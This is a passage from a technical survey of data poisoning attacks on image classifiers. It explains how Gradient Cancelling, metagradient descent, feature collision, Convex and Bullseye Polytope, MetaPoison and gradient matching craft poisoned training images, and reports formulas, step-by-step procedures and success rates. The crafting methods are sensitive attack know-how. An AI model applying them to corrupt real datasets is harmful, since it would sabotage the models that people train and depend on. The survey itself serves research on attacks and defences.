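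The bound applies to one exact set of weights, however, and an attacker doesn't need to reach those weights exactly. With 3% poisons, the ResNet-18 victim still lost 13.73 points of accuracy, compared with 21.69 when Lu and colleagues overwrote its weights directly. An attacker can also choose a less confident target model, which requires fewer poisons. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression makes it less confident without changing its predictions. On MNIST, this change alone increased the accuracy loss at 3% poisons from about 23 points to 44.

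The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy victims lost when the number of poisons was 3% of the number of clean training points.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Wrong labels | TGDA | Gradient Cancelling | Gradient Cancelling, clipped pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
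| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |

The last column matters for any real attack. In the unclipped version, the attacker can give pixels values outside the range of the clean training images. In the first layer of a network, a pixel's value multiplies the gradient, so extreme pixels help a few poisons offset a large amount of clean data. Similarly, in a small regression experiment, Lu and colleagues found that the poisons moved further from the clean data as their number fell. Clipping the pixels to the clean range reduced the attack's effect on MNIST by 39% to 51%.

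### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, returned to metagradients, which account for the victim's entire training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, makes metagradients practical to compute for large networks by storing only a few training states at a time. Each state consists of the weights and whatever else the optimiser carries from one update to the next.

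The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order. REPLAY divides the training run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each one. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state, dividing it into k smaller segments in the same way, and repeats this until k consecutive states are in memory. The algorithm carries the derivative back through those states, deletes them, and moves to the previous segment. Training must be deterministic for the reruns to reproduce the original states, so the batch order, augmentation and all other random choices have to stay fixed.

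For T updates, REPLAY keeps about k · log_k(T) states in memory and performs as many updates as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With k = 16, a run of 4,096 updates therefore needs about 48 stored states instead of 4,096, but takes roughly four training runs' worth of updates. Differentiating each update is also slower than performing it, because it requires a backward pass through a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues nevertheless used the method on models with up to two billion weights, to choose training data rather than poison it.

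#### Making the derivative useful

An exact metagradient can still be useless, because a deep network goes through thousands of updates and a small change to the data can alter all of them. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the metagradients often contained infinite values and generally did not help in choosing which direction to change the data.

They traced the problem to a lack of smoothness, meaning the slope changes too abruptly as the training data changes. To measure smoothness, they trained a network three times: on the original data, on data with a small random perturbation to 1,000 images, and on data with twice that perturbation. If training is smooth, a weight that rises after the first perturbation should rise again when the perturbation doubles. Their score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how often the two movements agree in direction, counting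 weights that move further more heavily.

Using this score, they looked for changes that would make the training of ResNet-9, a small image network, smoother. The most important were scaling down the output of the last layer and placing batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it. Widening the network also helped, and the version they attacked also used average pooling, which takes the mean of each image patch instead of its maximum. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Following the metagradient also raised the validation loss much more effectively in smoother versions of the network.

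#### The attack and its results

The poisons begin as 1,000 ordinary training images. At each step, the attacker trains a new model from random weights on a freshly shuffled training set with the current poisons in it, and computes the metagradient g of its loss on a batch of validation images. The update is

z ← Π(z + η · sign(g)),

where z holds the poisons, η is now the attacker's step size, and Π moves any value outside the valid range back to its nearest limit. Because the update uses only the sign of g, every pixel moves the same distance however large its derivative. Retraining from new random weights each time also discourages poisons that work only on one particular run.

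Engstrom and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by altering 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. Test accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The 14-point drop is more than five times the percentage of images altered. Under the same conditions, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

That is far less than the 13.73 points Lu and colleagues reported. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to requiring every poison to be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is plausible because Gradient Cancelling relies on strong gradients from a few poisons, and clipping removed about half of its effect on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 the drop almost disappeared. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and training recipes, and Engstrom and colleagues don't report a result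 for Gradient Cancelling with unrestricted pixels on their own network. The constraint probably explains much of the gap, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

Their own attacker can change an image's pixels without having to stay close to the original, and can also change its label, even to a mixture of several classes. A person checking the data could therefore reject many of the poisons. The attacker also knows the victim's network design and training recipe.

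An attacker can't make the victim adopt the smoothing changes, so Engstrom and colleagues added the finished poisons to the training data of the ordinary version of the network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The poisons kept about 70% of their effect when the pooling, the position of the normalisation and the output scale all changed. An attacker can therefore use a smooth surrogate to produce poisons for a victim that is too irregular to differentiate through. But Engstrom and colleagues did not test the poisons on a substantially different architecture, such as a vision transformer, so the 10-point drop is little evidence of how well they would work on a victim whose design the attacker doesn't know.

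### Crafting new poisons at every update

Poisoning is much easier for an attacker who can watch training as it happens. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) is based on an idea from distributed training, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers as a gradient, and earlier research showed that this can make a model useless. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can send only images and labels could do the same.

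In one attack, the attacker first decides which gradient would do the most harm, then searches for images that produce a gradient as close to it as possible. The search method comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct someone's training images from the gradients they shared. Unlike those shared gradients, which real images produced, a malicious gradient may have no matching image, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a deep network has far more weights.

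Bouaziz and colleagues tried to reproduce three kinds of malicious gradient:

- One reverses the average gradient of the batch, so that the update raises the loss. If the poisons are 1% of the batch, their gradient has to be more than 99 times as large as the clean average.
- Another turns the average gradient at right angles to the clean one, so that training stalls.
- The last shifts the clean average by a multiple of its normal variation, which helps the poisons to get past a server that discards unusual gradients.

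Poisoning as little as 1% of the data this way reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The attack worked with different optimisers and even against a defence that averages only the gradients closest together. It was generally less effective than sending malicious gradients directly, but it could do equally severe damage.

This is far more than the 14 points that metagradient descent achieved, but the attacker also has far more access. They see the model's current weights before every update and can add newly crafted poisons to every batch. They don't see the clean images in the batch, but they can estimate its gradient using other data from the same distribution. Each poison has to work only once, on weights that the attacker already knows, so the bilevel problem covers only a single training step. Someone who uploads poisoned images for a web-scraped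 dataset has to finish them before training starts, and the same images must do harm throughout a run that the uploader can't observe.

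## Poisons that copy a target's features

A targeted attacker only needs to change the prediction for one image, whereas poisons meant to lower a network's overall accuracy have to outweigh tens of thousands of clean images. When the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network that the attacker knows, it can be enough to craft poisons for which the network's last layer receives features similar to the target's.

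That layer receives only an image's features φ(x), never the image itself. If there are two classes, say ship and frog, it computes a score

s(x) = w · φ(x) + a,

and predicts "ship" when the score is positive. Suppose that the training set contains a poison p labelled "ship", and that the victim has learned this label, so s(p) is positive. For the target t, which is a frog,

s(t) = s(p) + w · (φ(t) − φ(p)).

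The size of the last term can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the two sets of features. If that distance is less than s(p)/‖w‖, which is the poison's distance from the decision boundary, the target's score is also positive and the victim classifies the frog as a ship. Training tends to increase s(p)/‖w‖ because the poison is in the training set. The target isn't in the training set, so only other frogs with similar features limit how far the boundary moves away from the poison.

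### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack called feature collision. The attacker picks a base image b from the class that the target should end up in, and looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, so that a human checker still gives it the base image's label. Starting from b, the attacker alternates between two steps:

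1. The forward step moves the pixels a short way, with step size λ, down the gradient of the first term. Call the result x̂.
2. The backward step replaces x̂ with (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ), a weighted average of x̂ and the base image. With λβ = 0.25, for example, the new image is 80% x̂ and 20% base.

The attacker needs the target image and the exact weights of φ, but none of the victim's training data. Because the penalty doesn't reliably keep poisons looking clean, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) prefer a perturbation bound in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*. The attacker then drops the penalty and clips the pixels to the bound after every gradient step.

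#### When the victim trains only the last layer

Shafahi and colleagues first repeated Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task on Inception v3. They took each of 1,099 test images in turn as the target, added one poison to 1,800 clean training images, and trained a new last layer. The attack succeeded every time, whereas Koh and Liang had flipped 57% of their targets by altering one training image. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and accuracy on other test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

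The attack still succeeded every time with pixel changes limited to 2/255. This limit is tight but looser than Koh and Liang's, so comparing 57% with 100% somewhat overstates feature collision's advantage.

The perfect score also depended on the size of the training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit any labels as long as no two images were identical, and the victim was certain to learn the poison's label. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average to put the poison on the wrong side, mostly during the first pass over the data. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally possible. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested feature collision on CIFAR-10 against a known ResNet-18. It succeeded in only 15% of trials at 8/255 and 35% at 22/255, even with 500 poisons. CIFAR-10's low resolution may be part of the reason, since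 a small image gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. Shafahi and colleagues had found that higher-resolution base images needed fewer crafting steps.

#### When the victim trains every layer

A single poison stopped working when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues used a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, pretrained on CIFAR-10. They made a poison from a frog image so that the network would classify an aeroplane image as a frog. Before fine-tuning, the poison's features overlapped with the aeroplane's. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, the aeroplane's were still among those of other aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved.

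The collision had relied on a flaw in the early layers, which mapped two very different images to nearly the same features. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrected the flaw. This is similar to adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on deliberately misleading images so that it classifies them correctly.

Shafahi and colleagues got around this by making the poisons harder to separate from the target. They first blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, a step they call watermarking:

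b ← γt + (1 − γ)b,

with the opacity γ set to 0.2 or 0.3. They also used about 50 poisons made from different base images. To keep the target apart from all of these, the network would have to learn features that distinguish it from 50 varied images that each contain part of it. In successful attacks, fine-tuning moved the target's features towards the base class along with the poisons', and the last layer's boundary still barely changed.

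With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. In an example with one target, the attack failed without the watermark, without the feature-collision step, or when all the poisons came from the same base image. A 30% watermark can change a pixel by as much as 76/255, far more than the usual bounds allow. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a checker who doesn't know the target would rarely notice the watermark, but they concede that some of the poisoned frog images didn't look clean.

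The success rate also depended on the target. It was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found a similar pattern with a more careful measure. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. When the victim fine-tuned only its last layer, feature collision succeeded much less often on images that the clean networks had consistently classified correctly. The finished clean networks classified all the targets in this comparison correctly, so the easy targets weren't just images that the networks already got wrong. An average over random targets can therefore hide many that are hard to attack.

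Zhao and colleagues note that the effect of a successful attack gradually wears off if the victim later retrains on new clean data. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same feature-copying objective to backdoors in speech classifiers, where the poisons copy the features of recordings that contain the trigger.

### Why a collision need not carry over to another network

A feature extractor discards most of the information in an image, and two extractors can discard different things. In a toy example, images have two pixels and each extractor computes one feature. Extractor A adds the pixels, and extractor B subtracts the second from the first. The target is (4, 2) and the base image is (2, 3). Changing the base to (3, 3) makes a poison that collides perfectly with the target in A, where both have the feature 6. In B, the target has the feature 2 and the poison has 0, so they don't collide.

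Real networks trained on similar data have more in common than A and B, so a poison that resembles the target in one network can partly resemble it in another. An attacker can encourage this by crafting poisons that collide with the target in several surrogates at once. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that such poisons often failed on networks the attacker hadn't used. The poisons also began to look like the target, because each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers that every poison must match. When the target was a fish and the poisons were photographs of hooks, a fish's tail became visible in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

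### Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues proposed a looser condition than requiring every poison to match the target. The target's features need only be a weighted average of the poisons' features.

Placing the target between poisons can work better than placing a poison close to it. Suppose φ produces two numbers and the target's features are (1, 1). A poison at (0.8, 1.2) is only 0.28 away, but a vertical boundary at 0.9 still separates the two, so a victim can learn the poison's label and classify the target correctly. If a second poison is added at (3, −1), ten times as far from the target, the target lies on the line between the two poisons, so no straight boundary can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other.

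The same holds for any number of features, poisons and classes. Suppose that

φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + c_kφ(p_k),

where the weights c are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex polytope, or convex hull, of the poisons. Take any linear last layer that labels every poison "ship". For each rival class i, the score for "ship" is higher than the score for i on every poison p_j:

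(w_ship − w_i) · φ(p_j) + (a_ship − a_i) > 0.

Multiply the inequality for each poison by its weight c_j and add them all up. The weights sum to 1, so the constant term stays the same, and the weighted features sum to φ(t):

(w_ship − w_i) · φ(t) + (a_ship − a_i) > 0.

"Ship" therefore beats every rival class on the target too.

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else. Let u be the point of the polytope nearest to the target, and draw a boundary halfway between u and the target, at right angles to the line joining them. If a poison lay on the target's side, a small step from u towards that poison would stay inside the polytope and end closer to the target. But u is the nearest point, so every poison is on the other side.

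#### What the proof requires

The guarantee applies to a victim only if the target lies inside the polytope in the victim's own feature space. Placing the target inside the polytope in a surrogate's feature space doesn't ensure this, because the victim's extractor may arrange the same images differently. The victim must also learn the label of every poison. Zhu and colleagues assume that it will, since image networks often keep improving after they have fitted their training data. They chose their victims' training settings to ensure that the victims learned these labels.

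Containment is also fragile when there are few poisons. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a network's features have hundreds or thousands, so almost any small difference between two extractors will move the target at least slightly out of the polytope. Zhu and colleagues' case for transfer therefore depends on the attack still working when the target is close to the polytope but outside it. If an attack can tolerate a small distance ρ, feature collision requires the target to be within ρ of a single poison, while Convex Polytope requires it to be within ρ of some point in the polytope, which is a larger region. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee transfer to a network that the attacker has never seen.

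#### Crafting on several networks

The attacker uses m surrogates with feature extractors φ₁ to φ_m, and minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

while keeping every poison within the perturbation bound. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights cᵢⱼ, so the target can be in a different part of the polytope in each one. The attacker repeats three steps up to 4,000 times:

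1. Hold the poisons fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate, by gradient steps that keep the weights non-negative and summing to 1.
2. Hold the weights fixed and change the poisons' pixels by one gradient step.
3. Clip the pixels to the perturbation bound.

Using more surrogates makes the poisons less dependent on any one network, but all the surrogates have to fit in memory. Zhu and colleagues used up to 18, made by training six architectures at three dropout rates each. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units and scales up the rest to compensate. It is normally used during training to prevent overfitting, but the attacker also leaves it on while crafting the poisons. Each crafting step then uses a slightly different version of every surrogate, which adds variety without using more memory.

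When the victim fine-tunes every layer, the attacker also builds a polytope from the outputs of several earlier blocks of each surrogate. Fine-tuning changes the final features, and a polytope built from those features alone rarely survived the change.

The attacker needs the exact target image and enough data like the victim's to train good surrogate models, but not the victim's weights, its outputs or, in the black-box tests, its architecture. In the main experiments, the surrogates were trained on the same images as the victim's feature extractor, which gives the attacker a considerable advantage.

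### Bullseye Polytope

Zhu and colleagues described feature collision on several networks as a special case of their objective, with all k weights fixed at 1/k. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, point out that this is wrong. Fixing the weights only requires the poisons' mean to match the target, whereas feature collision requires every poison to match it. They made the equal-weight version into an attack of its own, which minimises

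½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

When the target's features equal the mean of the poisons' features, the proof for linear classifiers still applies, because a mean is a weighted average. The target then sits near the middle of the polytope, whereas Convex Polytope gives the attacker no reason to improve the poisons once the target is just inside the edge.

Two poisons at (0.8, 1.2) and (3, −1) have a Convex Polytope loss of zero for a target at (1, 1), because weights of about 0.91 and 0.09 put their weighted average exactly on the target. But their unweighted mean is (1.9, 0.1), which is 1.27 away from the target. If the victim's feature extractor moved the target to (0.7, 1.3) and left the poisons where they were, the target would lie beyond the end of the line segment between them. Bullseye Polytope would move the poisons until their mean was on the target, for example to (−0.1,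 2.1) and (2.1, −0.1). The segment would be the same length, but the same shift would leave the target well inside it.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the weights in Convex Polytope start out equal, but the step that optimises them soon favours the poisons nearest the target. With five poisons, the final weights were on average about as concentrated as if only three poisons had been used with equal weights. To check that the benefit came from centring and not just from fixing the weights, they also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The more even sets generally did better.

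On a network that the attacker knows, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 95% to 100% of the time in the tests by Han and colleagues in which feature collision succeeded 15% to 35% of the time. Within a small perturbation bound, it is presumably much easier to make 500 poisons match the target on average than to make each one match it.

#### Cost

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. Finding them took about 15 of the roughly 17 hours that Convex Polytope needed to make five poisons on 18 surrogates. The table gives the average crafting times, in minutes, that Aghakhani and colleagues measured.

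| Setting | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Bullseye Polytope, three dropout draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning, 5 poisons, 4,000 steps | 1,002 | 47 | 88 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 poisons, 1,500 steps | 1,180 | 15 | 98 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning, 10 poisons, 800 steps | 603 | 7 | – |

Aghakhani and colleagues report in their summary that their Bullseye attack is 12 times faster than Convex Polytope, taking 98 minutes instead of 1,180. That figure is for a slower version of the attack, which computes each poison's features three times per step with different units switched off and averages the results. Dropout makes the Bullseye loss very noisy because the poisons' mean has to match a single point that moves each time different units are switched off, and averaging reduces this noise. Without averaging, the attack was about 79 times faster than Convex Polytope for full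 fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues later found that a single attack on one graphics card took 40 seconds with feature collision, 100 seconds with Bullseye Polytope and more than an hour with Convex Polytope. Their experiments required thousands of attacks, so they left out Convex Polytope.

#### Several photographs of one object

Bullseye Polytope requires the same knowledge as Convex Polytope, including the exact target image, which is hard to predict when the target is a real object. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features with the mean features of several photographs of the object. The attacker then needs those photographs instead of the exact test image, but no extra poisons.

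The researchers tested this on pictures of cars on a rotating platform, taken every three or four degrees. The attacker used up to ten evenly spaced views of a car to make five poisoned frog images, and the researchers tested the victim on the remaining views. Using five views instead of one made the attack more successful on those remaining views. With last-layer fine-tuning, it worked on about half of them, even though the attacker didn't know the victims' weights. Only the angle varied in these pictures. A car on a street would also appear in different light, at different distances and against different backgrounds, and the attacker would need photographs that covered those changes too.

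## Poisons that copy a target's effect on the weights

Poisons that copy a target's features depend on the victim's feature extractor staying close to the surrogate's. When the victim trains from scratch, its features change with every update, and it learns to tell birds from dogs on a dataset that already contains the poisons. It need not develop the flaw that made one dog photograph resemble one bird in the surrogate's feature space.

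In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with dogs as poisons and birds as targets, and it failed at every budget. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) gave the older objectives a better chance by putting them into the paper's crafting procedure. With a budget of 1% and ε = 16/255, feature collision succeeded in about 1% of runs on ResNet-18 and Bullseye Polytope in about 4%. On a six-layer convolutional network, they succeeded in 53% and 79% of runs, but with ε doubled to 32/255.

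### MetaPoison

The attacker needs poisons that push the weights in a useful direction at every stage of training, even as the network's features change. Back-gradient optimisation looks for such poisons by differentiating through many steps of one training run, but it did no significant damage to a deep network. Huang and colleagues argue that differentiating through so many steps can be counterproductive, because numerical errors grow with each step and an exact derivative for one run fits that run too closely.

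MetaPoison looks only two updates ahead. Write J(θ) for the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target image when it carries the label that the attacker wants. Starting from weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇θ L(θ₀),

θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇θ L(θ₁),

where L is the training loss on the clean data and the poisons together. The attacker then differentiates J(θ₂) with respect to the poisons' pixels and changes the pixels to lower it.

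Poisons crafted this way on a single network work only on that network at that moment of its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used many surrogates at different stages:

1. Train 24 surrogates for different lengths of time, from no training at all up to 23 epochs (passes over the training data).
2. Copy each surrogate's weights, train the copy for two updates on data that includes the poisons, and compute J.
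3. Average J over the 24 copies, move the poisons' pixels one step to lower the average, and clip them to the perturbation bound.
4. Train each surrogate itself for one more ordinary epoch. When a surrogate passes the last stage, restart it from new random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the poisons have had 60 updates.

Each round takes a lot of computation because the attacker repeats the two-update calculation on successive batches until they cover the whole dataset. Crafting 500 poisons took about six GPU-hours.

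The number of surrogates mattered most. Poisons crafted on one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with more surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised success from 51% to 60%. Looking two to nine updates ahead worked about equally well, while looking only one ahead gave worse poisons.

Two updates are far too few to change the target's label. Huang and colleagues used a form of J that falls below zero when the attack succeeds, and in one crafting run its average dropped from about 9 to about 4 and stayed there. The attack works because a small push in the same direction, repeated over thousands of updates, can add up to a large one. This makes the crafting loss a poor measure of the poisons' strength. It stopped improving after about 25 crafting steps, but the poisons kept getting more effective against real victims for up to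 200.

#### Results on the surrogate's architecture

Huang and colleagues limited the perturbation to 8/255 plus a slight shift in colours. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten target images and trained six victims from scratch per target. When victim and surrogate had the same architecture, a budget of 1% gave success rates between 40% and 90%, depending on the architecture and the classes. ResNet20, a 20-layer network, classified target birds as dogs 72% of the time. Success fell sharply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single poisoned dog image was occasionally enough against ResNet20.

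The victims used no augmentation by default, which made the attack easier. Random crops and flips weakened it somewhat but didn't stop it. The poison budget also counts only the poisons used, as Huang and colleagues took their 500 from a set of 5,000 that they had crafted together. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked better than 500 crafted directly. They suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier. This would help an attacker who posts many images online, since the victim may collect only some of them.

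MetaPoison also outperformed feature collision when the victim fine-tuned every layer. It reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images and needed no watermark. In a successful attack with five poisons, training moved the target across the class boundary even though the poisons' features didn't overlap with the target's before or after fine-tuning. When victims trained from scratch, the target's features moved steadily towards the poisons' class as the other classes separated.

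J can be any loss, so the attacker can pursue goals other than giving the target the poisons' own label. Huang and colleagues altered bird images so that victim networks would misclassify another bird as something other than a bird, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs at a budget of 10%. Someone could use the same approach to avoid recognition by a system trained on their photographs. The method was much weaker at lowering overall accuracy, raising the error by only a few percentage points.

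### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew*, whose authors include all five of MetaPoison's, replaces MetaPoison's look-ahead with a simpler calculation. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with a wrong label, the victim would learn that label like any other, and the target would affect the victim only through its gradient. The attacker can't add the target, but can alter permitted images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction.

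Let g_t be the gradient of J, which is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and let g₁ to g_P be the gradients of the P poisons with their own correct labels. The attacker takes a surrogate already trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and minimises

1 − ⟨g_t, Σ gᵢ⟩ / (‖g_t‖ · ‖Σ gᵢ‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. This comparison involves all the network's weights, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the feature extractor.

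The dot product ⟨g_t, Σ gᵢ⟩ also appears in the one-step formula for a poison's effect. If the victim takes a small step against the poisons' gradient, J changes by approximately

−η ⟨g_t, Σ gᵢ⟩.

J therefore falls whenever the cosine is positive, even though the victim is only fitting the poisons' correct labels. Geiping and colleagues divide by the gradients' lengths because gradients change so much in size during training that they can't be matched exactly at every stage. On ResNet-18, matching by cosine succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 61% for minimising the distance between the gradients. Minimising the distance worked better in very narrow versions of the network.

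#### What the convergence argument assumes

A small step in the right direction doesn't guarantee success over a whole training run. Geiping and colleagues give conditions under which it would. Suppose the victim uses plain gradient descent on the full training loss L, and let M limit how fast the gradient of J can change as the weights move. By the reasoning in their proof, a step lowers J if

η · M < cos γ · ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇L‖,

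where γ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number for the rest of training, the gradient of J shrinks to zero. The victim then settles at a point where small changes to its weights no longer lower J.

The assumption about the cosine is strong because it concerns the gradient of the entire training set, including the clean images, at every set of weights the victim passes through. The attacker has aligned only the poisons' gradient, and only at one set of weights. Even if the assumption holds, J may stop falling before the target's label changes. The argument also doesn't cover training on random batches, which is how victims train in practice.

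There is some reason to expect the alignment to carry over to other weights. With no perturbation bound, the attacker could turn a poison into a copy of the target, and its gradient would then match at any weights. A bounded poison can only approach this. Geiping and colleagues tested how well it does by tracking the cosine while training one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18. The cosine was positive for both at first, then turned negative for the clean network, as expected when a network learns the target's true class, but stayed positive on average for the poisoned one. At a budget of 1%, a batch of 128 images contains only about one poison, so this agreement is weak in any single batch and has to build up over the run.

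#### Restarts and augmentation

The attacker starts with images from the class they want the model to assign to the target, and adds a random perturbation within the bound to each. The attacker then takes 250 optimization steps, clipping the pixels after each one. Cutting the number of steps to 50 reduced the success rate from 91% to 40%.

The matching loss isn't convex, and some starting perturbations lead to better poisons than others. Geiping and colleagues ran the procedure eight times from different random perturbations and kept the set with the lowest loss. Choosing between the sets doesn't require training a victim model, so an attacker can make the poisons more reliable by running the procedure more times.

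Augmentation is a bigger obstacle. Poisons crafted without it succeeded every time against victims that didn't use it, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. A crop or flip moves the altered pixels, and the resulting gradient may no longer point in the right direction. Success rose back to 91% when the poisons were randomly shifted, cropped or flipped at every crafting step and the gradient was computed through that operation, so that the pixel changes accounted for it. Geiping and colleagues found that this could be as effective as an ensemble of eight surrogates without adding computation.

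An attacker who uses data augmentation must still guess correctly whether and how the victim augments. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, ran the same attack against photographs of cars. When the attacker augmented and the victim didn't, success fell from 82% to 12%.

#### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Crafting requires only the poisons and one trained surrogate, which makes it feasible to attack ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker can download the surrogate rather than train it. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days. The table shows their results for victims with the surrogate's architecture, all trained from scratch with augmentation. Each trial had one target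 image.

| Data and network | Budget | ε (out of 255) | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six-layer convolutional network | 1% | 32 | 10 targets, 8 victims each | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 10 targets, 8 victims each | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 100 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, four surrogates | 1% | 8 | 100 | 55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 10 targets, 1 victim each | 80% |

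Halving the perturbation bound on CIFAR-10 roughly halved the success rate. At the same bound, the success rate was higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 despite a much smaller share of poisons, but the ImageNet rate comes from only ten attempts, eight of which succeeded. The ImageNet attack also used slightly more poisons, roughly 600 compared with 500, and larger images, which help the attacker.

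A budget of 0.05% may be within reach of a real attacker. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scraped dataset of about 400 million images, by buying expired domains that it linked to. That share is smaller, but it amounts to about 40,000 images.

Geiping and colleagues also ran MetaPoison on ResNet-18 at the same budget and a bound of 16/255. It succeeded in 42.5% of runs, compared with 90% for gradient matching. The comparison is somewhat unfair because MetaPoison's designers had tuned it for a bound of 8/255 with an additional colour shift.

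The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact training set. In five trials on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, so the victim trained on only about half the poisons. Four of the five attacks still succeeded.

Attacking several images at once is harder because each target has its own gradient to match. With the budget fixed at 1% on CIFAR-10, success per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 4% increased the rate for four targets to only 65%. As with feature collision, success depends on the target. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and found that the success rate varied widely within this one class, so an average over ten targets is imprecise.

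### Matching length as well as direction

The cosine doesn't depend on how long the gradients are. Suppose a model has two weights, the mislabelled target's gradient is (3, 4), and two poisons have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2). The poisons' gradients add up to (1, 2). Their cosine with the desired gradient is

(3 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (5 × √5) = 0.98,

which is nearly perfect. But the sum is 2.83 away from (3, 4), and less than half as long.

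With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the mislabelled target would lower J by about 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, while a step on the two poisons lowers it by about 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. This may not be enough once the batch includes clean images. If the clean images' gradients add up to (−2, −2), they raise J by about 1.4, so the combined step raises it by about 0.3. With poisons whose gradients added up to (3, 4), the combined step would have lowered J by about 1.1.

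Small gradients are a particular problem for clean-label attacks. The surrogate already classifies most of the images correctly before the attacker alters them, so their loss and its gradient are small, while the target's gradient is large because its label is wrong.

Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine loss by the squared distance between the two vectors. Both factors must be small for the best result, and multiplying them avoids having to balance two quantities of very different size. For the poisons in the example, the product is 0.016 × 8 = 0.13. Chen and colleagues compare averages rather than sums, which changes the distance but not the cosine. The average of the two poison gradients is (0.5, 1), at a distance of 3.91 from the desired gradient.

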